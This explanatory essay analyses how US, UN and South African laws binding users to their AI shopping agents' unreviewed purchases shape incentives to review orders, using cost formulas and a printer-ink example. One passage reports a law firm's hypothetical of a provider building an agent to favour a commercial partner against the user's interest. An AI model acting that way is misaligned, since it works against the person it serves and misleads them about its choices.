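# How rules that bind users to their software agents' unreviewed acts affect the incentive to supervise

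## Being bound by a software agent, and when checking it pays

In commerce, a software agent is a program that can place an order, accept a contract or send a payment without a person reviewing the act first. The usual candidate for responsibility for these acts is the user, the person or firm the program acts for. A rule that binds users to acts they never saw gives them a reason to supervise their software. Several other factors determine how strong that reason is and whether users check carefully or just click "approve".

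Take an ordinary case. The owner of a small office tells a shopping agent to reorder printer ink whenever the price drops far enough, and goes to bed. At three in the morning the price drops, and the agent orders cartridges for a different printer. The seller's system accepts. By the time the owner wakes up the box is on a van, and putting things right will take $80 in return postage, markdown on the returned goods and somebody's time. (The $80 is the real waste, whoever ends up paying for it. The price of the ink is a separate matter, since that money only changes hands.)

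Software agents that can make purchases for users already exist, though they are still clumsy. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes checkout features inside OpenAI's chatbot and an Amazon feature, "Buy For Me", that passes a customer's payment and address details to other merchants. According to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), customers still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase in June 2026, and a speaker at the magazine's technology conference listed liability among the big unsolved questions.

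### Whose act, which contract, whose loss

Attribution means treating an act as a particular person's act, so that its legal effects fall on that person. The ink order shows why three easily confused questions are separate: whether the order was yours, whether you have a contract, and whether you must pay for the resulting losses.

The clearest general answer to whose act the order was comes from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws that national legislatures can adopt. Under its Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide (UNCITRAL 2025), the parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing an act. If they haven't, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that may help to identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who stood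 to benefit. All three describe the office owner. It makes no difference that the owner was asleep, because the user need not know about the individual operations. Nor is a surprising outcome enough on its own to defeat attribution.

UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so attribution only links the output to some person rather than to the software itself. The statutory term "electronic agent" can mislead because the software has not agreed to act for anyone. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes, citing the standard American restatement of agency law, that an agent in the usual legal sense is a person who has agreed to act for someone else.

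Under the Model Law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it, but it may still refuse on any other ground, such as the ordinary rules on mistake. American law is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 of the 50 states have adopted, as probably binding the user even without human review, except for some errors that the user had no opportunity to prevent or correct.

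UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves it to other law to decide who finally bears the $80 loss. Attribution will ordinarily be a preliminary step towards liability, but it doesn't settle who pays, and the user keeps any claim they may have against the provider, the company that supplies the agent. The owner may also return the ink. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that disappointed buyers will turn to returns and to chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment, and warns of the resulting risks for issuers, merchants and merchants' banks. Mastercard has asked its own customers whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the person who delegated the purchase should pay for a wrongly ordered pair of blue briefs.

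A private contract can try to close all these gaps at once. TechSpot reports that the American retailer Target changed its terms on March 22, 2026, to cover a shopping agent built on Google's Gemini. The terms, as quoted in Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, say the agent's purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", so the customer has to pay for them. The customer must also review what the agent does and promptly report anything unauthorized, but may not do so in practice.

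### No review, rubber-stamping and real review

A user can respond to an agent's proposed act in three ways. With no review, the act takes effect without anyone looking at it. With rubber-stamping, the user approves the act without checking it. With real review, the user does a check that takes effort and has a real chance of catching an error. For the ink order, real review would mean walking down the corridor to compare the cartridge number on the screen with the one inside the printer, which takes a minute or two.

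Rubber-stamping and real review can both leave the same record, a click, which will cause problems for any legal rule that relies on human approval. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some described prompting and approving throughout while caring only whether the final result seemed to work. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes" and "no", and that this wasn't a problem of awareness, more one of discipline. Others realised they hadn't evaluated the output only afterwards, when something went visibly wrong.

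Some people fail to check without having decided not to. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerized cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their full definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers two sorts of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An owner who thinks "it would have warned me if the ink didn't fit" risks this error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when an owner approves the wrong cartridge because the agent marked it "compatible", though the right number is printed on the old box nearby. The strength of the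 bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must account for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Rubber-stamping is something a person does, sometimes deliberately, whereas automation bias is a tendency that can spoil a check even when the person meant to make one.

### What a check is worth to the user

Any incentive to supervise has to work on a person. Kolt points out that fines and pay schemes have no obvious grip on software that doesn't value money, and that agents often fail through lack of competence where a human agent might fail through disloyalty. So consider the user's side of the bargain. Real review pays the user when:

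**error rate × chance of catching the error × loss × user's share of the loss > cost of checking**

The error rate is the share of the agent's acts that are wrong. The loss is the full cost of one wrong act that gets through, and the user's share is the part of that loss the user still bears after returns, chargebacks and legal claims.

In the ink example, a wrong order wastes $80, a check catches 70% of wrong orders, and each check takes $1 worth of the owner's time. Suppose the owner bears the whole loss. If the agent gets 1% of orders wrong, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.70 × $80, or $0.56, which is less than it costs. If the agent gets 3% wrong, a check saves $1.68 and is worth doing. But if the seller absorbs half the loss, a check at that error rate saves the owner only $0.84, so the owner is better off skipping it.

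The formula also gives the error rate at which checking breaks even, which is 1/56, or about 1.8%, if the owner bears the whole loss and about 3.6% if the owner bears half. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a simpler rule for factory inspection that the quality-control writer W. E. Deming proposed in 1986. The rule is to divide the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one, then inspect everything if the share of defectives is above the result and nothing if it is below. Deming's ratio has no term for missed defects or for losses that fall on someone else. Baudin complains that the cost of accepting a defective is hard to assess, since much of it is damage to reputation. A real user would likewise have to guess at the $80 figure.

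Any estimate of the chance of catching an error also deserves some suspicion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read a log of the agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In the formula, the redesign lowered the cost of checking and left the catch rate about the same.

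Users can catch more errors by putting in more effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the cost of checking as rising with the catch rate. A quick look finds the obvious errors, while the rest may take an independent recalculation or a call to an expert. In the ink example, suppose that $4 of effort would catch 95% of wrong orders. At a 3% error rate, the extra $3 saves only another $0.60, so the owner should stop at the $1 check. Even a sensible review will therefore miss some errors.

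Skipping a check can therefore be efficient for everybody, not only for the user. Over a thousand orders at a 1% error rate, the agent makes ten mistakes that waste $800. Checking every order would cost $1,000 and prevent $560 of that waste, so a legal rule that forced the user to check them all would cause a net loss of $440. An unreviewed act is thus not in itself a failure of supervision. At a 3% error rate, the thousand checks still cost $1,000 but prevent $1,680 of waste, so a user who skips them forgoes a net saving of $680.

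The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reasoned in roughly this way, checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or the task was trivial. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses work on overreliance with similar findings, in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Users should want only so much checking, though, since they bought the agent to avoid the work. Kolt says of human oversight in general that too much of it defeats the purpose of having agents.

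In this calculation, attributing the agent's acts to the user can raise the user's share of the loss towards 100%. It does not directly change the error rate, the catch rate or the cost of a check.

### Where the user's interest and everyone's interest part

If users bore the whole loss from an agent's errors, could pay it, and knew the error rate, they would have an incentive to check the agent's acts exactly when checking was worthwhile for society. Any of these conditions can fail, and even when all three hold, a badly written approval rule can lead users to check too much or too little.

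A person who can check an agent's work has less reason to do so when others bear some of the loss. In the earlier example with a 3% error rate, the owner bears half the loss, so a check worth $1.68 to everyone together is worth $0.84 to the owner, the only person who can make it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), which models the checking of AI drafts, describes the cost of a missed error as "paid by someone, often someone else". *Delegation and Verification Under AI* also treats a worker's interests separately from those of the worker's institution. An employee who approves a firm's purchases may bear none of the $80 loss, even when the law binds the firm.

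Users have less reason to check their agents' work if they couldn't pay for a mistake in full. This hardly matters for printer ink, but suppose a firm with $20,000 in assets has an agent that can commit it to a contract that would lose $100,000. If the agent makes that error once in a thousand contracts, and a $30 check would catch it 70% of the time, the check prevents an expected $70 of loss. But the firm can lose only its $20,000, so the check is worth $14 to the firm, which is less than it costs. This is true even if the firm is legally liable for the whole loss.

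Users may also misjudge the error rate. An owner who thinks the agent is wrong 0.3% of the time, when the true rate is 3%, will value a $1 check at about 17 cents and skip it. Good experience with the agent can cause this mistake. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. That may be sound learning or overconfidence, and the two feel much the same to the user.

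Lijo tested the effect of a wrong belief directly, but on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked short briefs, drafted by another AI, for wrong figures. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was given the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. It is unknown whether people would react as sharply. Lijo's model also suggests that trusting an AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. In its main example, where the AI's error rate is high enough that checking is clearly worthwhile, trusting it ten times too much wastes 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with missed errors, while trusting it ten times too little wastes about 7.

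Legal credit for an approval click is the subtlest of these problems, because it can turn a careful user into a rubber-stamper. Imagine a rule under which the owner bears the whole $80 if nobody approved the order, but only a quarter of it if the owner clicked "approve" on a confirmation step, a screen that asks for approval before the act takes effect. The intention is to reward human involvement. At a 3% error rate, these are the owner's expected costs per order, counting the click itself as free:

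| What the owner does | No credit for a click | Click cuts the owner's share to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Rubber-stamping | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Real review, then approval | $1.72 | $1.18 |

The credit changes the owner's cheapest option from real review to clicking approval without reading. It therefore produces a record of approval but removes the checking, and the total waste from wrong orders goes back up.

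A confirmation click can also protect the provider. The Future of Privacy Forum describes confirmation prompts as one way for providers to lower the risk that users will later escape a purchase by pointing to an error. The click leaves more of the loss with the user, which in theory gives the user more reason to read the screen. But if the protection depends on the user having had an opportunity to correct the error, the provider benefits from showing the screen but gains little from making it readable, and may lose sales if the screen slows the purchase.

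### Supervising without reading every order

Reading each order before it goes out is only one way of supervising an agent, and often a poor one. A user can also choose a better agent, restrict what it may do, or audit a sample of its past acts.

Choosing the agent may be the most important part of supervision. An owner who bears the whole loss pays $1.72 per order to use the agent with the 3% error rate and check its work, but $0.80 to use the one with the 1% error rate without checking. The better agent is therefore worth up to $0.92 more per order. Binding users to their agents' acts can thus improve supervision even if no orders are checked, provided the owner can tell which agent makes fewer errors.

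Purchase limits reduce how much a user can lose. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that fills a gap in its instructions, and its user ends up paying to keep 100 self-heating mugs of matcha running at once. A spending cap would limit that loss and take almost no effort per order. The Future of Privacy Forum lists purchase limits among the measures in use, along with alerts and logs of what the agent did and why.

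In longer tasks, the timing of checks matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and correct their mistakes in multi-step tasks. When users confirmed only at the end, one early error could spoil everything after it, but confirming every step was tedious. Confirming at intermediate points, chosen using a model of expected time, cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. Having a second AI system monitor the first would greatly reduce the effort of checking, though Kolt warns that the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent.

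Sample audits can estimate the error rate, the hardest number in the formula, but they require many observations. In Lijo's main example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below about 0.85%, and a user who wants 95% confidence of being under that line must audit 352 drafts without finding an error. For the ink, where the break-even rate is about 1.8%, the same confidence requires 167 orders with no errors found if the audits catch every error, and 239 if they catch only 70%. An office that buys ink once a week would need more than three years, and the agent will have changed several times by then. A provider that handles thousands of such orders a day could collect the evidence in a morning, so the provider is likely to know whether an order was worth checking, but the user seldom will.

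## The American statutes: bound even if nobody looked

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, probably binds the office owner to the ink order whether or not the order was worth checking. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (now the Uniform Law Commission), which drafts statutes for state legislatures to adopt, wrote UETA to stop people from escaping a deal merely because they had made it by computer. The act otherwise left contract law as it was. It covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

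### A contract no individual reviewed

Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action, or to respond to the other side's electronic messages or conduct, "in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual". Both the owner's shopping agent and the seller's ordering system fit this definition. A transaction is automated if, on at least one side, no individual reviews the acts or records "in the ordinary course". The drafters gave the example of a carmaker whose computer sends an order when stock information falls within preset limits, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and ships. If a clerk at the supplier reads each order, the transaction is still automated, because no one reviews the carmaker's side. An owner who reads one ink order in fifty is presumably still making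 automated transactions, since the test is what ordinarily happens.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. According to the drafters' official comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. One of the comment's examples, a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information, differs from the ink order only in what triggers it.

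Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The drafters wanted to block the argument that no human intended the contract. They explained that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

The drafters put the rule most bluntly in their prefatory note, which legislatures do not enact. They wrote that machines people program and use "will bind the user of the machine, regardless of whether human review" of the transaction took place. The enacted sections are more qualified. Under section 14 a contract "may be formed", and section 9 leaves the effect of an attributed record to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. So the ink order is the owner's act, but whether the owner owes money for it depends on ordinary contract law, under which the owner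 usually will.

None of these sections reduces an owner's obligations because the owner looked. An owner who compared the cartridge numbers and misread one is as bound as an owner who was asleep. This avoids the problem with rewarding approval clicks, though it may seem harsh.

### Software that learns

The drafters bound the user because they regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has "no independent volition of its own". But in the comment on section 2, the National Conference acknowledged that within UETA's useful life, electronic agents might be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". It quoted a 1996 law review article on computers that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and said that if this happened, courts could construe the definition of an electronic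 agent to recognize the new capabilities.

A user who wants to escape might read this as an invitation to treat learning software as something more than a tool. I​t is more natural to read it as an invitation to stretch the definition so that learning software stays inside it, since the whole purpose of UETA was to make electronic deals hold. (UNCITRAL left less to interpretation: its model law expressly covers automated systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner".)

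Deborah DeMott, who wrote the standard American restatement of agency law for the American Law Institute, also regards such software as a tool. Her forthcoming article, reviewed in Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), describes agentic AI as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and as the legal agent of neither. This view may help users. The law treats a person who acts through a human agent as having notice of material facts the agent knows. If software counted as a legal agent, the ink owner might be treated as knowing everything on the product page the software had read, including a list of incompatible printers, and would struggle to plead a mistake about the cartridge. Mik is wary of extending that doctrine to software, because it was made for human knowledge and what a neural network "knows" is hard to extract.

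The drafters' reasoning is weak where it locates the user's intention in the "programing and use" of the machine, because today the provider programs the shopping agent, not the office owner who uses it. The law firm Proskauer imagines a provider that builds its agent to favour a commercial partner even when the partner's goods are poor value. The user's intention and the programmer's would then differ. Proskauer doubts that such a bias would be enough to shift liability for a purchase away from the user, but expects harder questions where the two intentions differ more. For now, a user in a UETA state has to check for the provider's bias along with other sources of error.

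### Virginia's rule and the federal condition

The same drafters also produced the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) at about the same time. It governs deals in software, data and other computer information, and only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. It would cover a licence for the printer's software, but not the purchase of ink.

UCITA states the binding rule in its enacted text. Under section 107(d), which appears in the Code of Virginia as *Legal recognition of electronic record and authentication; use of electronic agents* (2000), a person who uses an electronic agent "that he has selected" is "bound by the operations of the electronic agent", even if nobody knew of the operations or reviewed them or their results. The section sets no standard of care for the selection, so a user who spent a week comparing agents is bound just as much as one who took the first in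 the list. A user who did not choose the agent, such as an employee whose firm installed it, could argue that the section does not apply to them personally, but the firm could not make that argument.

Section 206(a), in the Code of Virginia as *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), softens this rule. When two electronic agents make a contract, a court "may grant appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like". The next subsection, on contracts between an electronic agent and an individual, has no similar wording. The relief therefore applies to deals with software on both sides, where a human on the other end is least likely to notice something odd.

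Relief of this kind gives users less reason to check their agents' work. Few people would go to court over $80, so the effect hardly matters for small purchases. It could matter a good deal for a large software contract if users came to expect judges to undo their agents' mistakes. A judge could counter this by refusing relief to a user who had skipped an obvious and easy check. The word "appropriate" is broad enough to allow that, but the section doesn't require it.

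The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, known as E-SIGN, is more cautious. It prevents anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act contains no test for when an action is attributable, so, as Proskauer points out, that seems to depend on the terms of service and general contract law.

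UETA generally takes precedence over E-SIGN in states that have adopted it, so the federal condition matters most in New York, which has not. New York's own electronic signature law does not mention electronic agents, and Proskauer expects a court there either to apply E-SIGN or to look to UETA for guidance.

### Undoing your own slip

Section 10(2) of UETA does allow one escape for people who make mistakes. Suppose the owner goes to the seller's website in person, without the shopping agent, and types 100 when she means to order 10 cartridges. The seller's software accepts the order and nobody at the seller reads it.

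The owner may undo the order if the seller's software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, the owner must promptly tell the seller about it and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, following any reasonable instructions from the seller, and must not have used or benefited from them. Printing a page with one of the extra cartridges could end the right. The drafters explain that a mistake made in dealing with a person can often be corrected before anyone acts on it, whereas a machine may already have shipped the goods.

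Section 10(2) does not apply if the website offered an opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The drafters suggest that the seller's software could show a "confirmation screen" with all the information the customer entered, or send back a confirmation that the customer has to accept. The National Conference intended the rule to give businesses an incentive to build in safeguards, and to protect that incentive it barred the parties from contracting out of the rule.

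What earns the seller this protection is offering the step. Whether anyone reads it makes no difference under the section, and a customer who clicks straight through has lost the escape. Suppose that a website takes 1,000 orders, that 20 of them contain a slip, and that each slip wastes $80 if the goods go out. Compare a site with no confirmation step, a site with a screen so cluttered that nobody reads it, and a site with a clear screen that catches 70% of the slips. Reading the clear screen takes ten cents' worth of each customer's time, and the pause costs the seller ten sales at $10 profit each. If customers use section 10(2) whenever they can and have no other remedy, the costs are:

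| The seller's website | Cost to the seller | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation step | $1,600 | $0 | $1,600 |
| A screen nobody reads | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| A clear screen | $100 | $580 | $680 |

The seller does best with the screen nobody reads, which prevents no errors and moves their cost to the customers. A clear screen would save $920 overall but leave the seller $100 worse off. Real sellers have other reasons to prefer the clear screen, such as keeping their customers and avoiding returns. Once some kind of screen is in place, section 10(2) adds no further incentive to make it clear.

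The rule still has some merit. It makes sense for the seller to bear the loss when there is no screen, since only the seller can install one, and for the customer to bear it when there is a clear screen, since the customer can then prevent the loss for ten cents. Unlike a legal credit for clicking, section 10(2) also gives that customer a reason to read before clicking, because ten cents' worth of attention saves $1.12 on average.

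A court could hold that an unreadable screen is not an "opportunity". The drafters' example, a screen that sets out everything the customer entered, gives some support to that reading. Michigan's wording may support it more. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record*, the right depends on whether the seller's software "did not provide for the prevention or correction" of the error, with no mention of an opportunity. A Michigan customer could therefore argue that a screen has to help prevent errors, though the legislature may have left out "opportunity" only for brevity.

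### When the agent makes the mistake

In the cases so far, the human made the mistake, but users of software agents worry more about the software's mistakes. Several commentators suggest that section 10(2) covers those too. Stanford Law School says it lets customers reverse their shopping agent's transactions if the agent gave them no means of preventing or correcting an error, and that a provider's disclaimers can't take this right away. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar claim and says it holds "even if the user made the error".

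That last remark has the rule almost backwards. Section 10(2) applies only to an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another ...". In the original ink order, the owner made no error, and the software that chose the wrong cartridge was the owner's own. Official comment 4 removes most of the remaining doubt. It classifies an error resulting from the electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under section 10(1) if that applies and otherwise under the general law of mistake. The comments are not law, but courts commonly rely on them when interpreting uniform acts.

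The commentators' reading is partly defensible. Suppose the owner types the wrong printer model into the shopping agent. That is a human error, and the agent could be described as the provider's software, which would mean the owner was dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". This argument works best when the provider is also the seller, as when a retailer's own shopping assistant takes the order. If the seller is a separate company, it is harder to see why the owner's mistake in dealing with the provider should undo the contract with the seller. Section 10 concerns errors in transmissions "between parties to a transaction", and the provider is often not a party to the sale.

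Owners in Maine have a slightly better argument. The *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 1999) refer to the electronic agent "of a person", where the uniform text has "of another person", and on its face Maine's wording could include the individual's own agent. But the individual must still have made the error, so the rule doesn't apply when an agent picks the wrong cartridge from correct instructions.

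Section 10(1) may help with the software's own errors, and it encourages checks better than the neighbouring provision does. It applies if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors. If only one party followed the procedure, that party may avoid the effect of an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following it too. For example, the owner and the seller might agree that both their systems will compare every order with a list of the office's printers. If the owner's system runs the comparison but a fault lets the wrong cartridge through, and the seller's system skips the comparison that would have caught it, the owner can probably get out of the order.

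Under section 10(1), unlike section 10(2), the seller loses only if its check would have caught the error, so a useless procedure gives neither side an advantage. Section 10(1) also applies to firms and to machine errors, not only to individuals and human errors. But it requires the parties to have agreed on the procedure beforehand, which a carmaker and its supplier may do but an office buying ink will not.

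The law of mistake may still release the user. Stanford Law School gives the usual test for a mistake by one party, from the American Law Institute's restatement of contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In Stanford's example, an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer going to a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent left the hotel a note mentioning the conference in Texas, the hotel might have had reason to know of the mistake.

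The ink seller had no such hint, because one cartridge looks much like another and the seller's system didn't know what printer was in the office. A better candidate for relief would be an order for 101 two-packs of dog food, which Proskauer imagines an agent placing after its user asked for two boxes of a brand called "101 Dalmatians". The law of mistake therefore helps most with errors so strange that a quick glance would have caught them, and offers little help with plausible errors that take real review to find.

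Whether the user bears the risk of the mistake is also unsettled. The restatement places the risk on a person who knows that their knowledge is limited but treats it as sufficient. A seller could argue that this describes anybody who lets software spend money unsupervised. If courts agreed, users who skipped review would also lose the mistake defence, while users who had made a real check might keep it. Stanford leaves open whether agents' unreliability is so well known that customers take the risk just by using them.

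### What a confirmation changes

Most providers avoid part of this problem by having the user approve each purchase. But an electronic agent, by definition, acts "without review or action by an individual", so it is unclear whether the shopping agent still counts as one if the owner approves the ink order before it goes out.

If the user approves a purchase, the software may not count as an electronic agent for the purchase itself. The words "in whole or in part" may still keep it inside the definition, since it searched and compared without help. E-SIGN's definition, as Proskauer quotes it, refers to review or action "at the time of the action or response". On that wording, approving the order just before it went out would probably count as review, but approving a general plan at six in the evening would probably not count as reviewing a purchase at three in the morning.

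Falling outside the definition would not release the owner, however. The transaction is still automated, because nobody reviews the order on the seller's side. The owner's click is the owner's own act, so section 9 attributes it to the owner without the rule about tools. Under UETA, a click made with the intention of buying can be an electronic signature. Section 14(2) also allows a contract between an electronic agent and an individual who does something they are free to refuse, knowing that it will complete the deal. The owner is therefore bound whether they approve an order or their software places it while they sleep, though approval is simpler for the seller to prove.

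Approval might give the owner a way out of the purchase that the sleeping owner lacks. An owner who approves the wrong cartridge has made a human error, and arguably made it in dealing with the seller's electronic agent. Relief under section 10(2) would then depend on whether the seller's software offered a chance to correct the error. The chance offered by the owner's own agent wouldn't count. The seller's website may also have had a confirmation page, but only the shopping agent loaded it. The seller would reply that the owner chose to send software to the checkout and could have read the order at home. That seems the more sensible answer, but the text doesn't require it. If the owner's argument succeeded, owners would have an incentive to approve orders without reading them, because approval would reduce their share of the loss.

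Approving a purchase is also different from agreeing to every term attached to it. Patel's *Contracting By Agent* (2026) describes a household agent that buys a suitable replacement product from a merchant whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The user's assent might lie in the original instruction, the standing settings, a confirmation in the chat, the agent's click at the checkout or the payment. Each is evidence of something different, and none automatically shows that the user accepted the subscription. Courts have generally enforced standard online terms because the customer could have read them. Patel thinks this reasoning is weaker when the customer never saw the checkout, though he expects courts to remain reluctant to strike out standard terms wholesale.

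Patel advises companies to decide in advance which event counts as assent, and to ask for confirmation at high-risk points. This supports supervision better than asking about every purchase. Proskauer warns that people who grow used to an agent may approve its transactions without vetting them. Confirming a long run of harmless purchases is likely to make people used to the agent.

### Courts and reformers in 2025 and 2026

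No published decision seems to have applied section 10(2) to an AI agent's purchase yet, and Stanford Law School called the consequences of the error rules "largely untested" in 2025. The nearest recent ruling concerns computer hacking. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, the user and not Perplexity has "accessed" Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the federal hacking statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court read that word as meaning a person. The Ninth Circuit left its August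 ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision is consistent with treating the software as a tool whose acts are the user's, but it does not establish that the user must pay for what the tool buys. The court was interpreting a different statute and deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. Its reasoning also depended partly on how this product works. The court observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A court might analyze a more independent agent differently.

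In the best-known case of a business held to its software's words, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Mik notes that the tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the website, not as a separate entity. The passenger won for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case is therefore an awkward precedent for UETA's rule, which binds users however careful they were. A business liable only for carelessness can protect itself by checking properly, even if an error gets through.

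Nobody appears to be in a hurry to revise UETA. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven new committees, none of them on UETA or software agents. The Commission's *Study Committees* lists a committee on artificial intelligence, but its subject is state governments' use of AI. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarizes a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, who expect courts to fill the gap with doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, and expect the results to be costly and unpredictable.

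Two other proposals would change who is responsible for the software. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, described in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), would create a federal registry of trusted agents and have them operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. That would address Proskauer's worry about an agent that favours its provider's partners, and would give providers more reason to check agents themselves. Delaware is considering a new kind of corporate entity for autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). If such an entity replaced the user as the contracting party, the user could lose only the money put into it, and would have little reason to check the agent's acts if that amount were small.

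## Three limits on being bound: South Africa, the UN model law and Quoine v B2C2

UETA leaves an agent's own mistakes mostly to general contract law. Lawmakers in South Africa and at the UN, and a court in Singapore, have tried to define more exactly when someone can escape a deal that no human reviewed. In South Africa, it matters whether a person could have read the terms. The UN test depends on what the other party ought to have realised, and the Singapore test on what a programmer had in mind months before the deal. None of these tests depends directly on whether the user checked anything.

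### South Africa: terms that somebody could have read

The South African rule, section 20 in Acts Online's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, 2002* (2002), starts much as the American statutes do. Under paragraph (c), a party who uses an electronic agent to make an agreement is "presumed to be bound" by its terms, whether or not that party reviewed them or the agent's actions. A presumption is normally weaker than a flat rule because evidence can rebut it, but section 20 does not specify what evidence would be enough. Paragraph (d) makes one exception, for a party "interacting with an electronic agent", who is not bound unless the terms were "capable of being reviewed by a natural person representing that party" before the agreement was formed.

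Paragraph (d) is easy to apply to someone who shops on a website themselves. If the seller's terms appear only after payment, the customer is not bound by them.

The ink order is harder, because both sides used software. The Parliament of South Africa (2002) defined automated transactions to include deals in which no natural person reviews either side's messages in the ordinary course of business. Section 20 therefore covers the order, but it is unclear whether the office owner is a party "using" an agent, a party "interacting with" one, or both.

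On a narrow reading, paragraph (d) protects only people who deal with the software themselves, not the sleeping owner. On a broad reading, the owner is bound under (c) but can escape under (d). The broad reading fits the text better, since (c) is "subject to paragraph (d)", which would be odd if no user of an agent could rely on (d). On that reading, the seller can also rely on (d), because the seller was interacting with the owner's agent too.

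Under the broad reading, much depends on the word "capable". The two systems settled the cartridge, the quantity and the price in perhaps a second. If paragraph (d) required enough time for a person to read all that, it would free both sides from nearly every deal between fast machines, and paragraph (b), which allows such deals, would have little effect. A court could instead ask whether the owner could have set the agent to hold orders for approval. But then an owner whose agent had no such setting could avoid a deal more easily, which would reward choosing an agent that nobody can supervise. Most likely, paragraph (d) requires the terms to be in a form people can read, in a place where they can find them.

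Even that is less demanding than it sounds. Pistorius (2009), in *The Legal Effect of Input Errors in Automated Transactions*, called paragraph (d) a drafting error that weakens the usual rules on incorporation by reference. Under those rules, terms on a separate page become part of a contract only if the contract refers to them properly. She argued that consumers would be bound by terms they could have reviewed, even if the reference to them was unclear.

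A seller can satisfy paragraph (d) either with a clear summary of its terms beside the order or with a vague link to them at the foot of another page. Suppose that one ink seller in a hundred has terms that turn a single order into a subscription, which costs an office $80 if it doesn't notice. Reading the summary takes 50 cents' worth of time and catches the problem 90% of the time, which saves 72 cents on average, so it is worth doing. Finding and reading the terms behind the link takes $2 worth of time, so a sensible owner won't bother.

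A test of reviewability therefore rewards the seller for making terms available, but not for making them quick to read, and it doesn't reward the customer for reading them. It is still better than no test, because customers can review terms only if they are available.

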